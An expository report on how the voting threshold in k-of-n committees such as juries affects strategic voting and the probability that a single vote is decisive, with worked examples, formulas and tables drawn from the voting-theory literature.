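# When one vote decides: how the threshold in a k-of-n committee shapes whether members vote on their private information

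## What is a k-of-n committee, and why ask when a vote decides?

A k-of-n committee is a group of n people who vote on a yes-or-no question and choose yes if at least k of them, the voting threshold, vote yes. In a committee of nine, simple majority means k = 5 and unanimity means k = 9. The threshold can also be below half. The US Supreme Court, for example, takes up a case if four of its nine justices vote to hear it.

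Juries are the standard example, and Scotland recently changed its k. Until 1 January 2026 a simple majority was enough to convict, or eight of 15 jurors, according to the Scottish Government's *Abolition of not proven verdict*. Under the *Victims, Witnesses, and Justice Reform (Scotland) Act 2025*, conviction now requires at least two-thirds of the jury, which means ten votes from a jury of 14 or 15, nine from 13 and eight from 12. If fewer jurors favour conviction, the jury must return a verdict of not guilty, so it always reaches a decision. A court that requires unanimity for either verdict may have to start a new trial when jurors disagree.

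Ten jurors are harder to persuade than eight, so raising the threshold for conviction from eight votes to ten protects the accused if each juror votes the same way under either rule. Since the 1990s, a number of theorists have argued that a careful juror would often vote differently, because the threshold affects what she should infer about the case from the fact that her vote decides the outcome.

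### The model

Duggan and Martinelli (1998), in *A Bayesian Model of Voting in Juries*, list three groups that fit the standard model: a jury, a company board considering an investment, and an academic department deciding whether to hire someone. In each, the members want the same thing (to convict the guilty, make a profit, or hire a productive researcher) and disagree only because they have different information.

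The state is the unknown fact that determines which decision is right. For a jury, the state is G if the defendant is guilty and I if he is innocent. Before seeing any evidence, all members assign the same probability to guilt, called the prior. Each member then receives one piece of private evidence, her signal, which is either g (pointing to guilt) or i (pointing to innocence). The signal matches the state with probability p, called its precision, which is above one half. Given the state, the members' signals are independent of each other, like separate tosses of the same biased coin.

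Jurors can have private evidence even when they all sat through the same trial. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1999), in *Elections, information aggregation, and strategic voting*, have in mind jurors with different expertise, so that an accountant gets more out of the ledgers and a nurse more out of the medical report. In the basic model, members cannot discuss what they have understood or abstain, and they all vote once, at the same time.

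The model also has to specify how bad each mistake is. In their 1998 work on unanimous verdicts, Feddersen and Pesendorfer used payoffs of −q for convicting an innocent defendant, −(1−q) for acquitting a guilty one, and 0 for a correct verdict, where q lies between 0 and 1. If a member believes the defendant is guilty with probability b, her expected loss is q(1−b) from conviction and (1−q)b from acquittal. Conviction has the smaller expected loss exactly when b is greater than q, so q is her threshold of doubt, the probability of guilt above which she prefers to convict. At q = 0.9, she regards a wrongful conviction as nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal. Her threshold of doubt reflects her preferences and need not agree with the voting threshold k, which the rules set.

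The recurring example in this report has twelve jurors, signals that are right 80% of the time, even prior odds, and q = 0.9. A juror who sees g and knows nothing else believes in guilt with probability 0.8, which is too low for her to want a conviction. If she knew that the g signals outnumbered the i signals by two, the odds of guilt would be 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, a probability of about 94%, and she would want to convict. The twelve jurors together may well have enough evidence to convict, even though none of them does alone.

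### The one case in which a vote matters

A member's vote changes the outcome only when exactly k−1 of the other n−1 members vote yes, and she is then called pivotal, or decisive. If k or more of the others vote yes, the answer is yes whatever she does. If k−2 or fewer do, the answer is no whatever she does, because her vote would bring the count to k−1 at most.

The value of voting yes follows directly. Suppose she is pivotal and the defendant is guilty. A yes convicts him and costs nothing, a no acquits him and costs 1−q, so yes is better by 1−q. Suppose instead that she is pivotal and he is innocent. Now a yes costs q and a no costs nothing, so yes is worse by q. Whenever she is not pivotal, both votes lead to the same verdict and the difference is zero. Weighting these cases by their probabilities, given the signal she has seen, yields

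gain from voting yes = (1−q) · Pr(G, pivotal | signal) − q · Pr(I, pivotal | signal).

Duggan and Martinelli prove a version of this for any losses from the two errors. However the other jurors vote, a juror's strategy affects her payoff only through the probability, in each state, that her vote is pivotal.

The formula is easier to read after a line of algebra:

gain from voting yes = Pr(pivotal | signal) × [Pr(G | pivotal, signal) − q].

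This expression separates the two effects of the voting threshold. The probability of being pivotal determines how much it matters that a member votes well. The difference in square brackets determines which way she should vote. She should vote yes if the probability of guilt, given her signal and given that she is pivotal, exceeds q. A member who is pivotal once in a million votes should vote the same way as one who is pivotal half the time if the bracket has the same sign for both, but she has much less reason to study the file beforehand.

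The direction depends on k through a single ratio. By Bayes' rule, the odds of guilt for a pivotal member are

prior odds × odds from her own signal × Pr(pivotal | G) / Pr(pivotal | I).

If a member is more likely to be pivotal when the defendant is guilty, the last ratio is above one and being pivotal is evidence of guilt. If she is equally likely to be pivotal in both states, being pivotal gives her no information about guilt, and she has only her own signal.

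### Three jurors, two rules

Feddersen and Pesendorfer work through a case with three jurors, p = 0.8, even prior odds and a threshold of doubt of 0.7. Call the jurors Ann, Ben and Cara, and suppose that Ben and Cara each vote yes on g and no on i. Ann then faces four possibilities.

| Ben | Cara | Probability if guilty | Probability if innocent | Ann pivotal at k = 2? | Ann pivotal at k = 3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
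| yes | yes | 0.64 | 0.04 | no | yes |
| yes | no | 0.16 | 0.16 | yes | no |
| no | yes | 0.16 | 0.16 | yes | no |
| no | no | 0.04 | 0.64 | no | no |

Under majority rule (k = 2), Ann is pivotal when Ben and Cara split. That happens with probability 0.32 whether the defendant is guilty or innocent, so a split gives her no evidence about guilt. If Ann holds g, her belief in guilt is 0.8, above her threshold of 0.7, and she votes yes. If she holds i, her belief is 0.2 and she votes no.

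Under unanimity (k = 3), Ann is pivotal only when Ben and Cara both vote yes, which is sixteen times as likely if the defendant is guilty (0.64) as if the defendant is innocent (0.04). Suppose Ann's own signal is i, which by itself puts the odds of guilt at 1 to 4. Multiplying by 16 makes them 4 to 1, a probability of 0.8. Since this is above 0.7, she does better to vote yes against her own evidence. The gain is small but positive: given her signal, she is pivotal with probability 0.16, so the formula gives 0.16 × (0.8 − 0.7) = 0.016.

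Ann does not see the other ballots, and given her i signal she should think it unlikely that Ben and Cara both voted yes. She reasons as if they had because otherwise her ballot does not change the outcome. Feddersen and Pesendorfer mention a result by Dekel and Piccione that strategic behaviour can stay the same when members vote one after another. In a symmetric setting, a member who assumes she is pivotal has already taken into account the information she would get from seeing earlier votes.

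### Informative, sincere and strategic voting

Ann's problem shows the difference between three ways of voting that everyday speech doesn't distinguish. Informative voting means following one's signal, with a yes on g and a no on i. Sincere voting means voting for the option one would choose if deciding alone, using only one's own signal. Strategic voting means voting for what is best given one's signal and what being pivotal implies about the others' signals.

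With a threshold of doubt of 0.7, Ann's informative vote and her sincere vote coincide, but in the twelve-juror example they differ. A juror there who sees g is only 80% sure of guilt and would acquit if she were deciding alone, so her sincere vote is no on either signal. Voting informatively would mean voting yes on g despite that. Strategic voting may agree with either, depending on k and on how the others vote. All the members in this model want the same verdicts, so a strategic voter is trying to help the group, not to deceive it or serve herself. When evidence comes in degrees, voting strategically means choosing a cutoff, which *Information Comparison of Order Statistics, with Applications to Auctions and Voting* (2026) defines as the signal at which a juror is indifferent between the two verdicts, given that she is pivotal.

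In the model described above, if eight members of a nine-member jury split four to four, their equally precise votes cancel, and the ninth juror is left with only her own signal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) uses a jury of this size, under majority rule, to illustrate strategic voting, but its juror reasons differently. She believes in guilt, notes that her vote matters only if her colleagues split four to four, infers that four competent people must then favour innocence, and concludes that she should vote to acquit. That conclusion does not follow in this model, because the other four votes favour guilt.

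The argument does work if signals of innocence are stronger evidence than signals of guilt. Suppose a juror sees g with probability 0.9 when the defendant is guilty and 0.4 when he is innocent. Seeing g then makes guilt 69% likely, but if her eight colleagues vote informatively and split four-four, that probability falls to about 4%.

The distinction between these kinds of voting matters because the classical argument for committees leaves it out. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved that if each member of an odd-sized committee independently has the same probability, above one half, of judging correctly, the probability that the majority is right rises with the committee's size and approaches one. If three jurors are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right 89.6% of the time. The theorem assumes that members vote according to their judgements, but *Information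 Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Austen-Smith and Banks, 1996) showed that members with a common aim may have reason not to.

### Equilibrium, and committees that ignore the evidence

Ann's reasoning assumed that Ben and Cara vote informatively, but they can reason as she does. If all three vote yes on every signal, Ann is always pivotal under unanimity and learns nothing from being pivotal. With an i signal, her probability is back at 0.2 and she wants to vote no. So neither "everyone votes informatively" nor "everyone votes yes" is stable at k = 3.

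Game theorists look for a Nash equilibrium. This is a set of voting strategies, one for each member, in which no member would gain by changing only their own strategy. In one equilibrium at k = 3, jurors with g signals vote yes and jurors with i signals vote yes only some of the time. Feddersen and Pesendorfer worked out this kind of mixture for juries of any size.

Almost every rule also has an equilibrium in which jurors ignore their signals. Suppose eleven of the twelve jurors vote yes regardless of their signals and k is at most 11. The twelfth juror's vote changes nothing, so she may as well vote yes too. As Duggan and Martinelli point out, convicting regardless of the evidence is therefore always an equilibrium when k < n, and by the same argument acquitting regardless is always one when k > 1. Both are equilibria for every threshold strictly between 1 and n. When k is at most 11, twelve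 jurors who all hold i signals could therefore convict unanimously, and none of them could change the verdict by switching her own vote.

At k = 1, it can still be an equilibrium for every juror to vote to acquit regardless of her signal, but for a different reason. If nobody else ever votes yes, a juror is always pivotal, so she learns nothing from being pivotal. In the twelve-juror example, a g signal raises her probability of guilt only to 0.8, below the 0.9 she needs to convict, so she votes no as well. Feddersen and Pesendorfer draw the odd conclusion that this jury never convicts anyone under the rule that requires only one vote to convict.

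Real committees may not fall into the first sort of trap, where members follow the crowd only because their own votes can't change the outcome. Suppose each juror has a small chance of marking the wrong box by accident, equally likely whether the defendant is guilty or innocent. Every juror is then occasionally pivotal, but when she is, she learns only that others have made mistakes, so she does best to vote as she would if deciding alone. In the twelve-juror example, this makes the jury that always convicts unstable, but the jury that always acquits remains stable because a juror deciding alone on one signal would acquit anyway.

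For this reason, most work focuses on responsive equilibria, in which votes depend on signals. Duggan and Martinelli prove that when evidence comes in degrees and its distribution meets fairly weak conditions, each threshold k has exactly one responsive equilibrium in which all jurors use the same cutoff. Changing k then changes both the number of votes needed and the cutoff.

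## How often does one vote decide when the others vote independently?

A member's gain from voting well is proportional to her chance of being pivotal. That chance is easiest to calculate when each of the others votes yes with the same known probability x, the yes-rate, and none of their votes depends on anyone else's. Any particular group of k−1 colleagues, the number she needs to be pivotal, votes yes while the remaining n−k vote no with probability x^(k−1) · (1−x)^(n−k). There are C(n−1, k−1) such groups, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b people out of a. So

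Pr(pivotal) = C(n−1, k−1) · x^(k−1) · (1−x)^(n−k).

In the jury model, votes are independent only given the defendant's guilt or innocence, so the formula applies separately to guilty and innocent defendants, each with its own yes-rate. If all twelve jurors in the recurring example follow their signals, the yes-rate is 0.8 for a guilty defendant and 0.2 for an innocent one.

The probability that a given juror in a jury of twelve is pivotal depends on the rule and the yes-rate as follows.

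| Yes-rate of the others | k = 7 | k = 8 | k = 10 | k = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.00002 | 0.00000002 |
| 0.5 | 0.226 | 0.161 | 0.027 | 0.0005 |
| 0.8 | 0.039 | 0.111 | 0.295 | 0.086 |
| 0.95 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.087 | 0.569 |

Under unanimity, a juror's vote decides the outcome when the other eleven jurors all vote yes. If each of them votes yes independently with probability x, this happens with probability x^11, which is about 1 in 2,000 when x is 0.5 and more than 1 in 2 when x is 0.95. Once x passes about 0.77, a juror's vote decides more often under unanimity than under a 7-of-12 rule.

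### What raises the probability and what lowers it

Start with the yes-rate, holding k and n fixed. The logarithm of the formula has slope

(k−1)/x − (n−k)/(1−x),

which is positive when x is below (k−1)/(n−1) and negative when x is above it. The probability therefore peaks at x = (k−1)/(n−1), where the expected number of yes votes among the others is exactly the number that makes her pivotal. For 7 of 12, the peak is at 6/11, or about 0.545. It is slightly above one half because she needs six yes votes and only five noes from her colleagues. Kaniovski (2007), in *The Exact Bias of the Banzhaf Measure of Power*, derives this peak for simple majority in committees of even size. In committees of odd size the majority peak is at one half, and under unanimity it is at x = 1.

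To see the effect of the threshold, divide the probability at k+1 by the probability at k. Most of the terms cancel, leaving

(n−k)/k · x/(1−x).

This ratio is above one exactly when k is less than nx, the expected number of yes votes from the whole committee. When the current threshold is below that number, raising it by one makes each vote decisive more often. With twelve jurors and a yes-rate of 0.8, the expected number is 9.6, so the probability that a vote is decisive rises until k = 10 and then falls.

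By this rule, Scotland's move from eight votes to ten in a jury of 15 can make a juror's vote decisive more often or less often. If each juror is equally likely to vote either way, the chance that a juror's vote is decisive drops from 0.21 to 0.12. If each votes to convict with probability 0.7, it rises from 0.06 to 0.20. The two thresholds give the same chance when that probability is about 0.57.

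When members are unlikely to vote yes, a threshold below half can make one vote more likely to decide the outcome than majority rule would. Suppose each of the nine justices of the US Supreme Court independently has a 10% chance of voting to hear a weak petition. A justice's vote is then decisive about 3.3% of the time under the rule of four and about 0.5% of the time under a rule of five.

The size of the committee is the least intuitive of the three. Add one member and keep k fixed, and the probability is multiplied by

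n(1−x)/(n−k+1),

which is above one exactly when nx is less than k−1. A newcomer can supply a yes vote that was missing or push the count past the point where a member's vote matters, and the first effect wins when yes votes are scarce. Take the 7-of-12 jury again. At a yes-rate of 0.4, a thirteenth juror raises each member's chance of being pivotal from 0.147 to 0.177. At a yes-rate of 0.5 she leaves it exactly where it was, at 0.226, and a fourteenth juror lowers it to 0.209.

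Committees that grow usually raise their threshold too. If n and k both increase by one, the probability that one vote decides is multiplied by nx/k, so a vote becomes decisive more often if k is below nx. Under unanimity, where k = n, the factor is x, so each added member makes a vote decisive less often.

### Square roots and exponentials

Suppose the committee grows and k grows with it, so that the share of yes votes among the other members that makes a member pivotal, a = (k−1)/(n−1), stays fixed strictly between 0 and 1. How the chance of being pivotal changes then depends on whether the yes-rate is at the peak, where that chance is highest.

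At the peak, x = a, the most likely number of yes votes among the other n−1 members is the one that makes her pivotal. Because they vote independently, that number has a standard deviation of √((n−1)x(1−x)). The spread therefore grows with the square root of n, and each count near the middle becomes less likely. By Stirling's approximation, her chance of being pivotal is about 1/√(2π(n−1)x(1−x)). For majority rule with x = 0.5 and n large, Napel's *Voting Power* (2017) simplifies this to √(2/(πn)). The approximation is good even for small committees. For twelve members it gives 0.230, and the exact value is 0.226. It gives 0.08 for 100 members and 0.008 for 10,000, so making a committee a hundred times larger makes each member's vote about a tenth as likely to decide.

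Away from the peak, the decline is of a different kind. Divide the probability at x by the probability at the peak, and the binomial coefficients cancel, leaving r^(n−1), where

r = (x/a)^a · ((1−x)/(1−a))^(1−a).

Since x^a · (1−x)^(1−a) is largest at x = a, r is below one at every other yes-rate, so the probability that one vote decides falls exponentially with n, on top of the square-root decline. For majority rule, r is 2√(x(1−x)), which is 0.8 at a yes-rate of 0.8. In a committee of 101 that decides by majority, if each member votes yes 80% of the time, each vote has about a 1 in 60 billion chance of being decisive.

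In *To vote or not to vote*, Owen and Grofman (1984) show that when the yes-rate x is close to one half, the probability that one vote decides under majority rule is roughly its peak value times e^(−2(n−1)(x−½)²). The probability changes little near the peak and falls steeply further out, and the larger n is, the closer to the peak the steep fall begins. In a committee of twelve, moving x about 20 percentage points from one half cuts the probability to a little over a third of its peak value. In an electorate of a million, 0.07 of a percentage point is enough. Owen and Grofman calculate that one vote among a million has a chance of about 0.0008 of deciding at x = 0.5, while one vote among 1,000 has a chance of the order of 10^−11 at x = 0.6. In *On Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention*, Meir and Ghalme (2025) give the same two rates of decline, in proportion to 1/√n when a tie is expected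 and exponential in n when any margin is expected, and note that both also hold in a model where the number of voters is random.

Owen and Grofman used these rates to calculate how many people would vote if they cared only about changing the result. Suppose the trouble of going to the polls is one thousandth of what a voter would gain if her side won, so that voting is worthwhile only while her chance of deciding the result is above one in a thousand. If the two sides are exactly level, about 640,000 people can vote before it stops being worthwhile. The number falls to around 10,000 if one side has 51% support, and to around 200 if it has 60%.

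### Votes as coin flips

Much of the literature on voting power fixes the yes-rate at one half, as if each member tossed a fair coin. All 2^(n−1) combinations of the others' votes are then equally likely, so a member's probability of being pivotal is the share of those combinations in which their vote decides the outcome. Lionel Penrose proposed this share as a measure of voting power in 1946, and the lawyer John Banzhaf arrived at it independently in 1965. It is now usually called the Banzhaf or Penrose-Banzhaf measure.

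The measure is most useful where members have unequal numbers of votes. Napel's example is a council whose three members hold 48%, 37% and 15% of the votes and decide by simple majority. Any two of them can pass a proposal, so each member is pivotal in two of the four ways the other two can vote. All three therefore have the same power, one half, despite their unequal shares of the votes.

Everyone in a k-of-n committee has one vote, so the measure is C(n−1, k−1)/2^(n−1) for every member, which is the x = 0.5 row of the table above. The expected number of yes votes is then n/2, so the threshold rule implies that simple majority gives members the most power and unanimity the least. By Napel's formula, if everyone flips coins, a member's chance of getting the outcome she voted for is one half plus half her power. That is 61% for a juror under 7 of 12 and barely over 50% under unanimity, where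 a juror who votes yes almost never gets her way.

In a committee of even size, the rule for ties determines which splits make a member decisive. If a motion fails when twelve members split six to six, a member decides when the other eleven divide six to five in favour. In an election where a coin toss settles ties, she would be half-decisive if the others divided six to five in either direction, because her vote would change a candidate's chance of winning by one half. Miller points out in *A Priori Voting Power When One Vote Counts in Two Ways* that her total chance of being decisive is the same under both rules.

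Random voting is an unrealistic assumption, but Miller defends it for judging a set of rules from behind a veil of ignorance, where we know each voter's position under the rules but nothing about her opinions. Kaniovski cites a related defence by Felsenthal and Machover, based on the principle of insufficient reason. If we don't know which issues will come up or how members will divide over them, we have no reason to treat one combination of votes as more likely than another. Members also need not be equally likely to vote yes or no. Straffin showed in 1977 that the same measure results if each member has her own probability of voting yes, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

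The Banzhaf measure is a reasonable way to compare constitutions, but it does not measure how often a vote decides in practice. Kaniovski shows that under simple majority with an odd number of members, the true probability is lower than the Banzhaf measure whenever members share a yes-rate other than one half. For 7 of 12 at a yes-rate of 0.8, the measure is too high by a factor of nearly six. When all 12 must agree, the measure is far too low: a juror whose colleagues each vote yes 80% of the time is pivotal about 176 times as often as the coin-flip model implies. Using the measure to argue that unanimity makes jurors powerless therefore assumes that jurors are as likely to acquit as to convict.

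### Half a percentage point

In an electorate of millions, the formula gives very different answers for yes-rates too close for an opinion poll to distinguish. *Casting the Decisive Vote* (Ord, 2023) contrasts Banzhaf's result, a chance of roughly 1 in √n, with one that the political philosopher Jason Brennan published in 2011 using the same model. *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome* (Barnett, 2020) sets out Brennan's example, in which there are 122,293,322 voters, as in the 2004 US presidential election, and each independently votes for the leading candidate with probability 50.5%. The chance that one vote decides is then less than 1 in 10^2,659. If the probability were exactly 50%, the chance would be about 1 in 14,000.

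The r in the exponential formula accounts for the gap. At x = 0.505, r² is 4 × 0.505 × 0.495 = 0.9999, but raised to the power of 61 million, half the number of voters, it is about 10^−2656. The standard deviation of the leading candidate's vote share in this model is 0.0045 percentage points, so a tie is more than 110 standard deviations from the expected result. Brennan's example also supposes that the better candidate's victory is worth $33 billion to the public. Barnett calculates that the expected value of a vote is then over a million dollars at 50% and 4.77 × 10^−2650 dollars at 50.5%.

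The chance of being pivotal is much less sensitive to the yes-rate in a small committee. Moving the yes-rate from 0.5 to 0.505 in a 7-of-12 jury changes a juror's chance of being pivotal by about 1%, from 0.226 to 0.228. A roughly correct yes-rate is therefore enough to use the formula for a jury, but not for a national electorate.

Barnett objects to Brennan's figure because the model behind it also gives absurd answers to an easier question. If a candidate leads by 50.5% to 49.5% among 500,000 voters, the model puts the trailing candidate's chance of winning or tying at less than one in a trillion. Real forecasts often miss by more than a percentage point, and candidates who trail narrowly in the polls do win. Brennan's figure therefore seems far too low, and in *The Probability of Being Decisive and the Ethics of Voting*, Brennan (2020) accepted Barnett's argument that this must be true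 of the binomial model's estimates. Ord adds the case of Victoria, Australia, where control of the upper house came down to a single vote in 1985, in an election with about 2.5 million voters.

For large elections, by contrast, Banzhaf's 1 in √n overstates how often one vote decides. Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx (2002) note in *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power* that coin-flip voting among a million people would produce a typical margin of about 0.1 percentage points, and real margins are usually much wider. Replacing one half with another yes-rate that is the same for every voter moves the expected result without widening the spread. The spread is so narrow because the model treats the yes-rate as known exactly, so elections differ only by chance.

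## How often does one vote decide when all members face the same unknown fact?

Jurors who follow their signals vote yes at a rate that depends on a fact they don't know. In the recurring example, each votes to convict with probability 0.8 if the defendant is guilty and 0.2 if he is innocent. Their votes are independent given the defendant's guilt or innocence but correlated overall, because a yes from one juror is evidence of guilt and so makes a yes from the next more likely. Two of these jurors agree 68% of the time, whereas two fair coin tosses agree half the time.

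The votes are still exchangeable, meaning that the probability of any pattern of yes and no votes depends only on how many yes votes it contains. In the 1930s Bruno de Finetti proved that an infinite sequence of exchangeable yes-or-no events behaves as though chance first drew a yes-rate x from some distribution and then settled each event independently, with probability x of a yes. *Effectiveness, Decisiveness and Success in Weighted Voting Systems* (Kirsch, 2017) gives the version for committees, which holds if one could keep adding members indefinitely and the votes would still be exchangeable.

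The chance that one vote decides is then the binomial formula averaged over the distribution of the yes-rate. If that distribution has density f(x),

Pr(pivotal) = ∫₀¹ C(n−1, k−1) · x^(k−1) · (1−x)^(n−k) · f(x) dx.

The chance that one vote decides has to be calculated separately for each possible value of the unknown fact, and only then averaged. The jurors in the example vote yes half the time on average, but putting 0.5 into the binomial formula gives 0.226 for a 7-of-12 rule. The correct figure, derived below, is 0.024.

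### Committees that cannot be extended

Some committees do not meet Kirsch's condition. Suppose a commission has six members from each of two parties, the parties take opposite sides, and everyone votes the party line. To an observer who doesn't know who belongs to which party, the votes are exchangeable, but exactly six are always yes, so a yes from one member makes a yes from another less likely. No distribution of yes-rates can produce this, because uncertainty about a shared rate can only make votes more likely to agree. Usher (2011), in *An Alternative Explanation of the Chance of Casting a Pivotal Vote*, compares such cases to drawing balls from an urn without replacement, and suggests that real voting may be closer to this than to independent draws.

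An exact formula exists for these committees too. Let P(j) be the probability that exactly j of the n members vote yes. As Ruff and Pukelsheim (2010), in *A probabilistic synopsis of binary decision rules*, point out, exchangeability divides P(j) equally among the C(n, j) patterns with j yes votes, so a given member is one of the j yes voters with probability j/n. She is pivotal if she votes yes and the total is k, or if she votes no and the total is k−1. Hence

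Pr(pivotal) = (k/n) · P(k) + ((n−k+1)/n) · P(k−1).

For the party-line commission, P(6) is 1, so a member is pivotal half the time at k = 6 or k = 7 and never at any other threshold. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) explains that exchangeability in a finite group gives either a finite-population formula or an approximation, and that an exact mixture of yes-rates requires more. The jury model meets that further requirement because one could always add another juror with an equally precise signal.

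### Two states, two peaks

With only two possible states, the integral reduces to a sum of two terms. If π is the prior probability of guilt,

Pr(pivotal) = π · C(n−1, k−1) · x_G^(k−1) · (1−x_G)^(n−k) + (1−π) · C(n−1, k−1) · x_I^(k−1) · (1−x_I)^(n−k).

In the recurring example, π is one half, and if all the jurors follow their signals, x_G is 0.8 and x_I is 0.2. Whether they have reason to follow them depends on what being pivotal implies about guilt. At k = 10, a juror is pivotal if exactly nine of the other eleven vote yes. The probability of that is 55 × 0.8⁹ × 0.2², or 0.295, if the defendant is guilty and about 0.00002 if he is innocent. Because π is one half, the overall probability is the average of the two, 0.148.

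| Probability that a juror is pivotal | k = 7 | k = 8 | k = 9 | k = 10 | k = 11 | k = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendant guilty | 0.039 | 0.111 | 0.221 | 0.295 | 0.236 | 0.086 |
| Defendant innocent | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.0002 | 0.00002 | 0.000001 | 0.00000002 |
| State unknown | 0.024 | 0.056 | 0.111 | 0.148 | 0.118 | 0.043 |

The chance that one vote decides is the same at threshold k as at 13 − k, because swapping guilt with innocence and yes with no leaves the example unchanged. For instance, k = 5 matches k = 8. The chance therefore peaks at both k = 3 and k = 10, and it is lowest at k = 6 and k = 7.

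A juror's vote is least likely to decide the verdict under simple majority because most votes are lopsided. The other eleven jurors cast 8.8 yes votes on average if the defendant is guilty and 2.2 if he is innocent. One vote decides at 7 of 12 only if the others split six to five, which means their signals misled at least five of them. A juror under unanimity decides the verdict almost twice as often as one under simple majority. If jurors voted by coin flip instead, one vote would decide more often under simple majority than under unanimity.

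These figures apply before the juror has seen her own evidence. After a g signal, she puts probability 0.8 on guilt, and her chance of being pivotal at k = 10 rises to 0.236. After an i signal, that chance falls to 0.059.

The twelve probabilities for k = 1 to k = 12 add up to one however the jurors vote, because the remaining juror is pivotal at exactly one threshold, whatever number of yes votes the others cast. The average over all thresholds is therefore 1/n, and changing the assumptions about voting can only move probability from some thresholds to others. Usher makes this point about elections, where a tie can be less likely than about 1 in n only if it is less likely than the average of the other possible results.

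### When every yes-rate is equally likely

Suppose now that the members know nothing about the yes-rate x, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The integral of x^(k−1) · (1−x)^(n−k) is (k−1)!(n−k)!/n!, and the binomial coefficient in front of it is (n−1)!/((k−1)!(n−k)!). Their product, the chance that a given member's vote decides, is 1/n.

An argument that goes back to Thomas Bayes reaches the same result without calculus. Suppose each of n people draws a random number between 0 and 1. Ann draws x, and everyone else votes yes if their number is below x. Each of them then votes yes with probability x, independently of the others. The number of yes votes is the number of people who drew a lower number than Ann. Since she is equally likely to hold any of the n ranks, the chance of exactly k−1 yes votes is 1/n, whatever k is.

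A member then has the same chance of deciding under unanimity as under simple majority, which Ruff and Pukelsheim call a "rather strange consequence". In a jury of twelve, that chance is 1/12, or 0.083. The threshold still changes how often the jury convicts. The probability of a conviction is (n−k+1)/(n+1), which is 46% at k = 7 and 8% at k = 12.

Ruff and Pukelsheim also calculate that the correlation between any two votes in this model is 1/3. The correlation in the recurring example is almost the same, 0.36, yet a juror there is pivotal 0.024 of the time at k = 7, compared with 0.083 in this model. So working out how often one vote decides requires the whole distribution of the yes-rate, not just the correlation between votes.

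The beta distributions offer a convenient range of shapes. Their density is proportional to x^(α−1) · (1−x)^(β−1), and the integral again has an exact solution:

Pr(pivotal) = C(n−1, k−1) · B(k−1+α, n−k+β) / B(α, β),

where B(a, b) is the integral of x^(a−1) · (1−x)^(b−1) from 0 to 1. With α = β = 1 this is the uniform case. Larger equal values gather the yes-rate around one half, and values below one push it towards the two ends. For twelve members the results are as follows.

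| Distribution of the yes-rate | k = 7 | k = 8 | k = 9 | k = 10 | k = 11 | k = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.5 | 0.226 | 0.161 | 0.081 | 0.027 | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
| Beta, α = β = 2 | 0.115 | 0.110 | 0.099 | 0.082 | 0.060 | 0.033 |
| Uniform | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Beta, α = β = ½ | 0.056 | 0.057 | 0.061 | 0.070 | 0.088 | 0.168 |

### One over n

The uniform result leads to an approximation for other smooth distributions. Seen as a function of x, the binomial term has an area of 1/n, and in a large committee nearly all of that area lies in a narrow band around x = k/n. If the density f changes little across that band, averaging gives

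Pr(pivotal) ≈ f(k/n) / n.

If k/n stays fixed, the numerator does not change with committee size, so the chance that one vote decides is proportional to 1/n. The approximation is reasonably accurate even for twelve members. With α = β = 2 and k = 7, it gives 0.122, compared with an exact value of 0.115.

I. J. Good and L. S. Mayer derived the 1/n rule for elections in 1975, and Chamberlain and Rothschild (1981) also derived it in *A note on the probability of casting a decisive vote*. In the Chamberlain–Rothschild model, as Usher describes it, chance first sets one yes-rate for the whole population and then determines each person's vote. Le Breton, Lepelley and Smaoui (2016), in *Correlation, Partitioning and the Probability of Casting a Decisive Vote*, credit Chamberlain and Rothschild with a strong argument for the model, which is that its predictions do not jump when the expected result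 moves slightly away from a tie.

In Jason Brennan's example of 122 million voters, a yes-rate half a percentage point from 50% made a decisive vote all but impossible because the model treated that rate as known exactly. If the yes-rate is instead uncertain and follows a normal distribution centred on 50% with a standard deviation of five percentage points, its density at one half is about 8, and the chance of a decisive vote is about 1 in 15 million. Moving the centre to 50.5% lowers that chance by about half a percent.

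The 1/n rule requires the yes-rate to have some probability density at the threshold. The recurring example has none at one half, because its yes-rate is either 0.2 or 0.8. If that jury grew to 101 members and decided by majority, one vote would decide about once in 60 billion verdicts. The chance would be the same if everyone knew the defendant was guilty, because an even split among the other 100 members is equally unlikely whether the defendant is guilty or innocent. Under a uniform yes-rate, one vote would decide once in 101 verdicts. Real cases probably fall between these two frequencies. If the strength of the evidence varies from trial to trial, the yes-rate spreads out around 0.2 and 0.8, which puts some density near one half.

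For someone about to vote, f describes her own uncertainty, so it depends on what she knows. Gelman, King and Boscardin (1998), in *Estimating the Probability of Events That Have Never Occurred*, therefore take the density from election forecasts. They note that a tie is more likely if a forecast gives one party 51% of the vote with an uncertainty of two points than if the uncertainty is ten points. If the forecast errors are normal, the approximation gives about 17.6/n in the first case and 4/n in the second. They object that the probabilities in models like Chamberlain and Rothschild's do not match what people know before an election, such as which way their state leans. Using economic data, polls and past results, they estimate that one vote had about a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a close presidential election like that of 1992, with roughly a tenfold difference between states.

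### Two indices, two assumptions

The uniform case also appears in the theory of voting power. In 1954 Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed an index that competes with Banzhaf's. It considers every order in which the members could join a proposal's supporters one by one. A member's index is the share of these orderings in which her support brings the total up to the threshold. If each member has one vote, every member's index is 1/n.

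The mathematician Philip Straffin traced the two indices to two assumptions about the yes-rate. Independence, where each member has a separate yes-rate, gives the Banzhaf measure, while homogeneity, where all members share one yes-rate drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, gives the Shapley–Shubik index. Each member votes yes half the time under both assumptions, but homogeneity makes the members' votes correlated. At 7 of 12, this correlation lowers a member's chance of being pivotal from 0.226 to 0.083.

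With a shared yes-rate, a member's vote decides less often, but she is more likely to get the result she votes for, because the others tend to vote as she does. Kirsch's formula gives her a 77% chance in a 7-of-12 committee with a shared uniform yes-rate, against 61% with coin flips. Under simple majority, this probability approaches three quarters with a shared yes-rate and one half with coin flips as the committee grows.

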